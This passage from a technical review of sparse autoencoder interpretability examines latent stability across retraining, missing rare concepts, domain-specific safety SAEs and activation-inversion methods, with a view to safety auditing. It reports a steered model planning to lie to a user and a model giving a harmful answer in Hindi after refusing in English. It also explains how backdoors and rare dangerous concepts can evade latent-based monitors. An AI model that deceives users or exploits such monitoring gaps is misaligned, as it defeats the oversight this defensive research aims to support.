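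The evidence on firing rate was mixed. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, and those that fired least often tended to appear in only one. But many unmatched latents fired more often than latents shared by all nine, and firing rates seemed to fall as the average match improved.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They measured consistency as the average cosine over all matched pairs (ignoring sign), and reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M after choosing the training settings that gave the most consistent results. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because the two numbers measure different things. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or four-fifths of the pairs match perfectly and the rest not at all.

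Their results by firing rate are clearer than the earlier ones:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent that fires on one token in a million falls in the top row. Fewer than 1% of the latents fire that rarely, and their cosines vary widely (the standard deviation is 0.28), so some match well and others barely match.

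Song and colleagues suggest that rare features are inconsistent across training runs because SAEs assign them too few latents. In artificial data where clusters of features differed in frequency, they found that the number of latents an SAE devoted to a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster ten times rarer got about 25 times fewer latents. When a few latents have to cover many features, there are many imperfect ways to do it, and different runs arrive at different ones.

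Having too many latents also causes instability. In another experiment, all the true features were equally common and the SAE had twice as many latents as features. It recovered the features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents had different directions in each run.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a similar view of common features from theory. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. Under some further conditions, they prove that a good dictionary with $m$ latents recovers any feature whose prevalence $p_i$ satisfies

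$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the combined prevalence of all features ranked below the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, and the more common ones were likelier to persist. These tests varied the size of the dictionary and not the seed, but they do suggest that retraining mostly disturbs the less common latents.

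How many latents reappear also depends heavily on dictionary size and the amount of training data. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that dictionaries of 15 latents matched at 93.3% across five seeds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, one type of SAE strictly matched 2% of the reference latents after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, though its reconstructions were already close to the reference's after 5 million. Reconstruction error can therefore be close to its final value while most of the latents are still changing.

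### What the unstable latents respond to

Comparing two runs gives little evidence of how likely a latent is to reappear, because it shows only whether the latent reappeared once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, up to 64 of them active at a time. Every run used the same billion tokens in the same order. Each latent in the anchor dictionary therefore had 95 chances to reappear.

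Training this many SAEs helps identify the least stable latents. If a latent appears in none of five other runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true stability is still 45%. If it appears in none of 95, the bound falls to about 3%. Many stability studies train only three to five SAEs, which is enough to estimate average stability over thousands of latents but too few to estimate the stability of any particular one precisely.

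Most latents were either very stable or very unstable, and the average stability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues then had a language model describe what each latent responded to. Unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as words that start with "wr" or contain "cran". Stable ones more often responded to meaning or grammar, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". Among latents whose descriptions worked reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

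More training didn't get rid of the tail. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. It varied a great deal between models and layers: 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% in layer 10, and only 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of the same size. (One larger dictionary on a Pythia model reached 47%, so the trend towards smaller tails in later layers isn't universal.)

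Few latents were stable in SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of latents from these SAEs could still score highly, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned. Stability is better evidence because it clearly separated the trained network from the random one.

The unstable latents in this experiment fired on about one token in 550, far more often than text mentions a nerve agent. A dictionary of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 probably has no latent for most of the narrow concepts that worry safety researchers, so those concepts wouldn't appear in either the core or the tail. Even if the descriptions showed that this small dictionary's unstable tail was just spelling fragments, a dictionary large enough to include rare dangerous concepts could have a very different tail.

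### How a subspace can reappear without its directions

When a latent fails to reappear, the other dictionary may still contain its information in another form. For example, two dictionaries might each have three latents in a plane, the first with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the second at 60°, 180° and 300°. Although strengths can't be negative, either dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two latents, because every point lies on one of its directions or between two neighbouring ones.

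Take the point (1, 0). The first dictionary needs only its 0° latent, at strength 1. The second uses its latents at 60° and 300°, both at strength 1:

$$(0.5,\ 0.87) + (0.5,\ -0.87) = (1,\ 0)$$

The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5), so none of the six latents has a match under the 0.7 rule, although both dictionaries can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly. If the points are spread evenly around the plane, a TopK SAE that allows two active latents gets the same loss with either dictionary, so the random starting weights determine which one it learns.

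Gerasimov and colleagues saw this happen to the twenty directions that shared a plane in their artificial data. They partly recovered the original directions by picking examples on which exactly one unstable latent was active, then subtracting everything the SAE had reconstructed except that latent's contribution. The remainders clustered around the true directions. The method relied on knowing how many directions to look for, and putting the recovered directions back into the SAE didn't improve its reconstructions.

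The evidence from real GPT-2 dictionaries is more mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main subspace of the unstable latents in one run accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for its own. They also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions spreads. It was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. The unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller region, but it still has about 450 to 500 dimensions, so knowing that a missing latent lies within it doesn't narrow the search much.

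If a dangerous concept lay in a region like this, every dictionary might represent it, but in a form that is hard to recognise. If the concept pointed along 0° in the example, the first dictionary would have one latent that fires on it, while the second would have two that fire together, each of which also fires on other things. A probe for a known concept avoids this problem because it doesn't need a dictionary. Retraining therefore causes more trouble for people searching for unknown concepts than for people checking for a known one.

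### The most important latents can be the least stable

Gerasimov and colleagues masked latents at random from each group and found that the stable ones mattered more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) instead examined the 50 latents that most increased the model's next-token loss when switched off one at a time. In five of the ten models studied (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models), only 4% to 13% of these latents reappeared in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents.

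The cause is a quirk of transformers known as massive activations. On a few tokens, often the first in a text, some entries of the activation take enormous values, and attention heads attend to these tokens by default. As a result, one direction, the first principal component, can account for nearly all the variance in the activations. In these five models it accounts for at least 93%. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately to get a low loss, but it can do so in many ways.

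Let the first coordinate be the dominant component, and suppose an activation is (14, 0, 0). Three training runs might find three solutions:

- Run 1 learns one latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and uses it at strength 14.
- Run 2 learns (0.28, 0.96, 0) and (0.28, −0.96, 0) and uses both at strength 25. Their contributions are (7, 24, 0) and (7, −24, 0), which add up to (14, 0, 0).
- Run 3 learns (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0.28, 0, −0.96) and also uses both at strength 25.

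All three reconstruct the activation perfectly. But the cosine between any latent from run 2 and any from run 3 is 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08, so none of them match.

Switching off one latent in run 2 changes the reconstruction to (7, 24, 0), with a squared error of 7² + 24² = 625. Switching off both latents leaves (0, 0, 0), with a squared error of only 14² = 196. Removing one latent produces more than three times the error of removing both, because the remaining latent's sideways part is no longer cancelled. Each latent therefore seems extremely important when tested alone.

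Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 latents like those in runs 2 and 3, about 1% of its total. These latents were partly aligned with the dominant component, and almost none of them reappeared in other runs. To test whether broken cancellation caused the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant component, leaving that component intact. In four of the five models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

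Subtracting the dominant component before training the SAE, then adding it back to the reconstruction, raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared to between 73% and 99.5% in the five models. Keeping the original SAE and leaving the partly aligned latents out of the ranking worked about as well. The latents that entered the top 50 were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. In a test of flipping a verb between "is" and "are" without side effects, five latents chosen from the old ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, while five from the corrected ranking succeeded 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

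Two Gemma models were exceptions: 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents reappeared without any correction. Their dominant component accounts for only 78% and 70% of the variance, respectively. Llama models fell in between. Across all the models, the larger the dominant component's share of the variance, the less often the top latents reappeared.

The reversal affects only the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 latents reappeared, compared with 60% of the top 300 and 47% of the whole dictionary. Over all latents, the rank correlation between importance and reproducibility was positive but weak, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. This is consistent with the masking results, since a random sample of latents contains few from the top 50. But with a correlation this weak, the stability of a single latent is a poor predictor of how much the model depends on it.

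Some of the reversal also depends on what "switching off" means. When Delisle and Tan set a latent's strength to another of its typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents reappeared without any correction, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Removing the dominant component did not make dictionaries more stable in general, and the overall sharing rate stayed between 44% and 68%.

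So some unstable latents have large measured effects and aren't especially rare, which means unstable latents can't all be treated as unimportant. This counterexample isn't very worrying for safety, because the latents jointly represent a simple component that every run captures and that a standard statistical method can find.

### Does unstable mean unimportant?

Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter" in the abstract of their paper's conference version. The experiment with random weights partly supports this. A latent that reappears in nearly every run is unlikely to be an accident of training, so researchers are right to trust it more. But failing to reappear isn't enough reason to ignore a latent.

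The best evidence for ignoring unstable latents comes from the masking experiment, where masking them did less harm than masking a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents fire less often, but masking four times as many still removed more activity. At the average firing rates, masking $N$ stable latents removes about $0.0044N$ active latents per token, while masking $4N$ unstable ones removes about $0.0072N$. So on ordinary text, unstable latents also seem to matter less each time they fire.

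However, a component that matters only on rare inputs, such as latent 2 in the toy example, has little effect on an average over ordinary text. If removing a component raises the loss by 10 nats on every token of one text in a million and does nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.00001 nats, assuming texts of equal length. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and an increase of 10 nats makes the correct token about 22,000 times less likely.) In GPT-2, after the correction for the dominant component, removing one of the top 50 latents raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, or 1,300 times as much.

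In practice the measured effect would probably be exactly zero. Delisle and Tan ranked latents on 75 Wikipedia articles, a reasonable sample for their purpose, but the chance that it includes even one of the relevant texts is less than 0.01%. Testing on more text would help with rare behaviours, but a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary text would have an average effect of zero in a sample of any size.

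Reconstruction scores share this weakness. When one component makes up a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is about

$$\frac{\text{total unexplained share}}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan report SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the overall variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained. The reconstruction could therefore omit a safety-relevant component without noticeably lowering the overall score.

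A better test is to measure a latent's effect only on prompts where the behaviour occurs. This is straightforward for a known behaviour, since one can collect such prompts, switch off a latent and see whether the behaviour changes. The test is much harder to run for a behaviour nobody has observed.

There seems to be no published study of how stable safety-labelled latents are. Researchers could take the latents labelled as deception, weapons or flattery in one dictionary, estimate the stability of each over dozens of retrained dictionaries, and compare them with unlabelled latents that fire equally often. Without that comparison, low stability might reflect only the rarity of the topic. They would also need to switch off each latent on prompts that bring out the behaviour, because a label doesn't establish that the latent affects the behaviour. The firing-rate results suggest that latents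 for common dispositions would be mostly stable and latents for narrow hazardous facts less so.

### A recurring direction can have a different effect

Even a latent that reappears may not do the same thing in both dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent from one SAE, separately removed its match from another, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change (a relative squared error of at most 0.25).

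Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. When the second SAE had random directions, none did. Every sampled latent got a partner, however poor, so many of the failures may simply be latents with no real counterpart. But a match at the usual threshold isn't enough to pass either. At the layer where the SAE operates, the same squared error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how similarly the latents fire across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two latents fire identically, $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1, and a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. To get down to 0.25 they would need a cosine of 0.875. When Li fitted cut-offs to predict which pairs would pass at the output, the cut-off for the directions came out at 0.96.

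The stable core under the 0.7 rule therefore consists of latents whose approximate directions recur, and probably fewer latents have effects that recur. Language models might differ from image models in this respect, but the formula applies to both. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends repeating any test of a latent's causal effect whenever the SAE is retrained. An auditor who has validated a deception latent in one dictionary can't assume that its nearest match in the next version will work as a monitor.

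### Remedies and their costs

Changing the sparsity rule is the simplest way to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strength | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
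| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. The more stable dictionary types explain less of the variance. JumpReLU comes closest to avoiding this trade-off. With 93 active latents, it explained as much variance as TopK did with 80 and had a third as many unstable latents.

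The example with three runs suggests why a penalty on strength helps. Run 1 has a total strength of 14 and run 2 has 50, so a penalty favours run 1, while plain TopK treats them equally. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. The share for the whole dictionary rose only from 46% to 57%. A penalty also has the drawback described earlier, that the SAE gains nothing from representing very weak features.

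Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK more consistent than SAEs that penalise activation strength. One possible reason is that their score averages over all latents, including the many in their penalised SAEs that rarely fired and matched poorly. They also prove that TopK dictionaries are unique under certain conditions, including that the data contain a rich variety of feature combinations. The proof uses $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples for $d$ latents with $k$ active. That is 940,800 examples for 16 latents with three active, and an astronomically large number for a realistic dictionary. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee stability for real SAEs.

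Another approach is whitening, which rescales the activations so that errors in low-variance directions count as much as errors in high-variance ones. This might help with safety because important features can have low variance. Gerasimov and colleagues found that moving towards whitening could reduce instability but made ordinary reconstruction substantially worse. On Qwen, Delisle and Tan found that whitening cut the error outside the dominant component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Removing the dominant component cut the error outside it by nearly as much and also lowered the total error.

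Weight regularization penalises large weights in the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried it on a small Pythia model, and the share of surviving latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. Among the surviving latents for which they could generate a valid description, steering also succeeded about twice as often. But roughly 90% of the latents died during training, leaving about 1,700 out of 16,384. The number of latents that met the matching rule therefore grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

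Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a smaller dictionary. They describe the latents that died as weakly used or redundant. A latent for a rare dangerous concept would also be weakly used on ordinary text, so this remedy could easily delete it.

Archetypal SAEs tie each latent's direction to representative points from the training data, so it depends less on the random starting weights. Fel and colleagues developed them for image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text and couldn't get competitive reconstructions. The method might also miss a rare concept if none of the representative points comes from an example of that concept.

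Some methods make it possible to predict instability without retraining. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaces the SAE with a simple clustering of activations, which depends on the order in which the data arrive. For a cluster with $n$ members and coherence $c$ (which is 1 if all members point the same way), the score

$$\log_{10}(n\,c^2)$$

predicts fairly well how closely the cluster will reappear when the order changes, with a rank correlation of about 0.68. The score favours large clusters. A tight cluster of 1,000 activations with a coherence of 0.9 gets 2.9, while a loose one of 100,000 with a coherence of 0.3 gets 4.0. A researcher who set aside the low-scoring clusters, as Rumbelow suggests, would tend to set aside small groups even if their members were very similar.

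The remaining option is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE, explained almost as much variance, and did about as well on standard benchmarks. The method takes more computing power because all the source SAEs have to be trained, and Barez and colleagues make the same point about combining seeds in general. Some of the chosen latents also became less stable during the further training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions are useful for reconstruction.

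For safety work, the bigger drawback of this method may be that it discards latents that appear in only one or two runs. Some of these would be worth keeping, such as the citation latent from the Pythia experiment. But with nine dictionaries of 33,000 latents each, and 35% of the latents in each dictionary found in no other, keeping them would give researchers about 100,000 extra latents to interpret.

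## Rare concepts that dictionaries miss: Claude 3 Sonnet and later tests

Retraining can show that a latent is unstable, but it can't reveal a concept that no run learned a latent for. To find those gaps, researchers have to compare a dictionary with concepts the model has demonstrably learned. Templeton and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

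They trained three dictionaries on activations from the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Many of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was 2% in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents. (This test would almost always classify a latent that fires on one token in a billion as dead, because the chance of it firing even once in the sample is about 1%. Most dead latents are probably just failures of training, but the test can't tell the difference.)

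Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But when the researchers looked in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To decide whether a concept had its own latent, the researchers ran a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count, while "especially Richard Feynman" was barely specific enough. This procedure misses a latent that ranks sixth or lower, or that Claude describes badly, so the true coverage may be higher than 60%. But the gaps clearly depended on how often people mention a concept, and there is no obvious reason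 why these errors would.

### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues checked whether the SAEs had latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one unambiguous name and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The count was too high for a few words, such as "lead". Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely had none.

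The frequency at which a concept had even odds of getting its own latent was similar across the four categories. In all three dictionaries, it was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | Even odds at slightly less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | one mention per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | one mention per 2.7 million tokens |
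| 34 million | 12 million | one mention per 12 million tokens |

Coverage rises along an S-shaped curve as concepts become more common, so some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it have one. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

The rule implies that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If 35% of latents stayed alive, as in the largest dictionary, it would need about 3 billion in total. Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight per activation entry, so with 5,000 entries the dictionary would have about 30 trillion weights. If an SAE needed 1,000 examples of a concept to learn it, it would also have to train on a trillion tokens.

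This extrapolates by a factor of almost 100 from three dictionaries trained on one model, so the numbers are rough. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected finding them all, in every layer, to take much more computing power than training Claude did.

Zipf's law, which they mention as a speculative explanation, would produce a rule of this form. It holds that the $n$th most common item in a collection has a frequency of about $c/n$, where $c$ is a constant. If $N$ live latents covered the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of these concepts would have a frequency of about $c/N$.

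Real dictionaries allocate latents less neatly. The smallest one had a single latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents nearby, with no counterpart in the smallest. The extra latents therefore represented both new concepts and finer divisions of old ones, as expected from the earlier calculation of what a latent saves.

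A concept below the threshold may still appear in the reconstruction as a combination of common latents, as in the New York City example, but an auditor would then have no single latent to label or switch off. For example, a rare nerve agent might appear as latents for chemistry, poison and the military firing together. Each would also fire on plenty of harmless text, and an auditor would watch for the combination only if they already had the nerve agent in mind.

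It is also unclear whether the missing concepts were too rare in Claude's training data or only in the SAE's, since both trained on similar mixtures of text. Training the SAE on more examples should help in the second case, but not in the first, where Claude would have formed no feature for a dictionary to recover. The London boroughs are some evidence for the second explanation, because Claude could name all of them, although that doesn't guarantee a separate feature for each one in the middle layer.

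### Latents for deception and weapons

Many topics that worry safety researchers are common enough to be above the threshold. Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, manipulation, sycophantic praise, insecure code, scam emails, treacherous turns and developing biological weapons. The latents they present for secrecy, sycophantic praise and insecure code come from the smallest dictionary, while those for treacherous turns and biological weapons come from the largest. This fits the idea that broad concepts need fewer latents than narrow ones, but these are selected examples, not a systematic comparison.

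Some of these latents changed Claude's behaviour when the researchers set them to artificially high values, a method called steering. When they set the secrecy latent to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned on a scratchpad to lie to the user. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Without steering, Claude claimed to have forgotten it, which is impossible for a model of this type. When the researchers set a latent for internal conflict to twice its highest observed value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

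Templeton and colleagues' warning against reading much into such latents also applies here. Claude's training text contains many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so one would expect it to represent them. The researchers also say their work doesn't show that any of the latents are useful for safety. They think it is more informative to study when the latents are active. Steering helps little with this, because it often pushes a latent well beyond any strength the researchers had observed.

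The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. The SAEs could therefore miss a disposition that is common in deployment if its component is active only in such conversations. Some latents did fire across many of these conversations, including one for dialogue and the idea of an assistant, but the SAEs had learned them from other kinds of text.

### Training a dictionary on one domain

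If an SAE misses rare concepts because it sees too few examples, training it on more of them should help. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with specialised SAEs. They started with a small seed sample of text about the domain of interest and searched a large general corpus for similar documents. They then continued training an existing general-purpose SAE on those documents.

For physics, they expanded a seed of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million tokens of web text and used it to adapt an SAE for Google's Gemma 2B. Searching by similarity of meaning worked better than searching by shared words, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format. Every search method beat continued training on the whole corpus. To see whether rare concepts benefited, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most directly promotes as the model's next word. The rare tokens in physics papers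 appeared on these lists much more often with the specialised SAE. (A token is only a rough stand-in for a concept.)

They also tried changing the objective. Instead of the average loss, tilted training minimises

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples in a batch, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average loss. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each example's share of the weight in training is

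$$\frac{e^{\,t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,t L_j}}$$

Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 10. Ordinary training gives the badly reconstructed token 0.1% of the weight. With a tilt of 1, its share is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 999e)$, or about 89%.

Tilting does the opposite of trimming, so it gives a glitch in the data as much extra weight as a real but rare concept. It also works only within a batch. With the 4,096-token batches that Muhamed and colleagues used, a one-in-a-million concept would appear in about one batch in 244, and tilting would have no effect on it in the rest. Finding relevant text first therefore matters, because it makes the concept more common in the training data.

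In a test with a tiny language model and only 64 latents, an extreme tilt reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the specialised physics SAEs, tilting produced latents that fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall, because the dictionary covers more rare concepts but gives less control over each one. They suggest tagging the latents most associated with rare concepts and investigating whenever one fires strongly. This could alert auditors, but they would still have to find out what made a broad latent fire.

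Their best-known result is a 12.5-point gain in accuracy, which came from a specialised SAE trained with the ordinary average loss. The task was to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. The classifier had trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender, and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses) was 24.4%. The researchers then switched off latents that carried information about gender:

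| Worst-group accuracy after switching off gender latents | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth of the dictionary | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth of the dictionary, classifier then retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The 12.5-point gain is weak evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in text and retraining the classifier reduced the gain to half a point. The rows for the reduced dictionary are more relevant, because keeping only an eighth of the latents simulates a dictionary that lacks some it needs. Specialised training recovered most of the lost performance, using 8 million tokens of general text that the researchers had found with only five example biographies.

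So a dictionary can sometimes gain missing latents without growing to a billion, which suggests that the SAE's own training data matter. But someone has to supply the seed, which Muhamed and colleagues list as a limitation. A probe has the same limitation, although a specialised SAE might find unexpected concepts within the chosen domain.

In *Safe-SAIL* (2026, first released in 2025), Weng, Zheng and colleagues trained SAEs specifically on safety topics, using questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They applied the SAEs to the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To find relevant latents, they had a language model remove the sensitive concept from each question while changing as little else as possible, and looked for latents that fired much more on the originals than on the rewrites. They described 1,758 safety-related latents.

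The number they found depended heavily on how many latents could be active at once. These results are for dictionaries of 20,480 latents, all trained on the same part of one layer:

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with by far the best reconstruction had no safety-related latents, so anyone choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error would have picked the worst one for finding them. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the small part of activation space that safety topics occupy, where fewer latents end up as they spread out more evenly. Another possible reason is that a tenth of the dictionary is active on every token, which would leave hardly any latent selective enough to represent a narrow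 topic.

The SAEs were trained on text about these topics, so the 1,758 latents aren't evidence that ordinary dictionaries capture rare dangers. The latents' descriptions are also approximate. Even when the best of three models wrote them, the average correlation between a latent's actual activity and the activity predicted from its description was 0.33.

Two of the case studies show the limits of relying on labelled latents. Three latents tended to fire on the addresses of pornographic websites but barely fired on OnlyFans, even though the model consistently identified it as an adult site. Other latents may carry that knowledge, or the association may be weaker inside the model than its answers suggest. In the other case, the model refused a request about child trafficking in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. Several latents for exploitation that were active in English were weak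 or silent in Hindi, so a monitor relying on them would have been less sensitive to the Hindi request than to the English one.

Most of this evidence is correlational, though Weng and colleagues got some of the expected changes in behaviour by steering a few latents. Their collection covers four sensitive but often discussed topics, and doesn't include deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) or self-replication.

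### Writing text that activates a rare latent

Even when a dictionary has a latent for a rare concept, finding enough text on which it fires to work out what it represents can take a very large corpus. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write such text instead. They adapted a copy of the open model Qwen3.6-27B so that it takes a direction $v$ as input and produces a short text $x$. Its reward is

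$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v,\, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation on token $t$ of the text. The writer therefore scores well if at least one token produces an activation that points in nearly the right direction. Unlike a plain-English description, the result is easy to check: one runs the text through the original model and sees whether the latent fires.

They tested the writer on 512 latents from a dictionary of 131,000 that it hadn't trained on, with equal numbers from each quarter of the firing-rate ranking. The table gives the share of latents that fired on at least one of the texts written for them:

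| Firing rate | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Most frequent quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| All | 83% | 89% | 94% |

De Schamphelaere and colleagues call this pattern a cliff rather than a gradient. In a larger sample of nearly 2,000 latents, eight attempts fired 42% of the rarest tenth and 74% of the next tenth. For the remaining, more common latents, the success rate stayed between 91% and 98%.

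The sharp drop doesn't appear in every dictionary. In one with 2 million latents, the success rate rose steadily with how common the latents were. Within eight attempts, the writer activated 18% of the rarest quarter, and 33%, 52% and 79% of the successively more common quarters. The writer had trained on other latents from this dictionary, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the lower scores. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that latents in a larger dictionary are narrower and therefore harder to activate, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the 89% is too optimistic for safety work, because by the threshold rule only a very large dictionary would include rare dangerous concepts.

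A shortage of suitable text doesn't explain the failures. The latents that the writer couldn't activate had fired a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 60.8 million tokens, or about once every 22,000 tokens. That is rare compared with the rest of the dictionary, but still about 45 times as frequent as a one-in-a-million concept. Their median peak was 8.6 times the threshold for firing.

Another language model, which saw 16 passages from the corpus on which the latent fired but not the latent's direction, did better than the writer. With eight attempts, it activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter, while the writer activated 62.4% of the same latents. Over all four quarters, both activated about 83% on a single attempt. The model with the passages had the advantage because it kept finding new ways to activate a latent, while the writer tended to repeat itself.

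The likeliest explanation is that a direction doesn't contain enough information about the context in which its latent fires. The failure rates for different kinds of latent support this:

| What the latent responds to | Failed after 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| A position in a template | 38% |
| Text copied from earlier in the passage | 34% |
| Formatted numbers | 27% |
| A position in a list or table | 25% |
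| Named people, places and organisations | 14% |
| Particular words | 5% |
| Topics | 2% |

If a latent stands for a topic, text about that topic will probably activate it. But if it fires on a space in a particular column of a table, the writer has to produce the table first, and may not be able to tell from the direction that a table is needed. The passages from the corpus already include the table.

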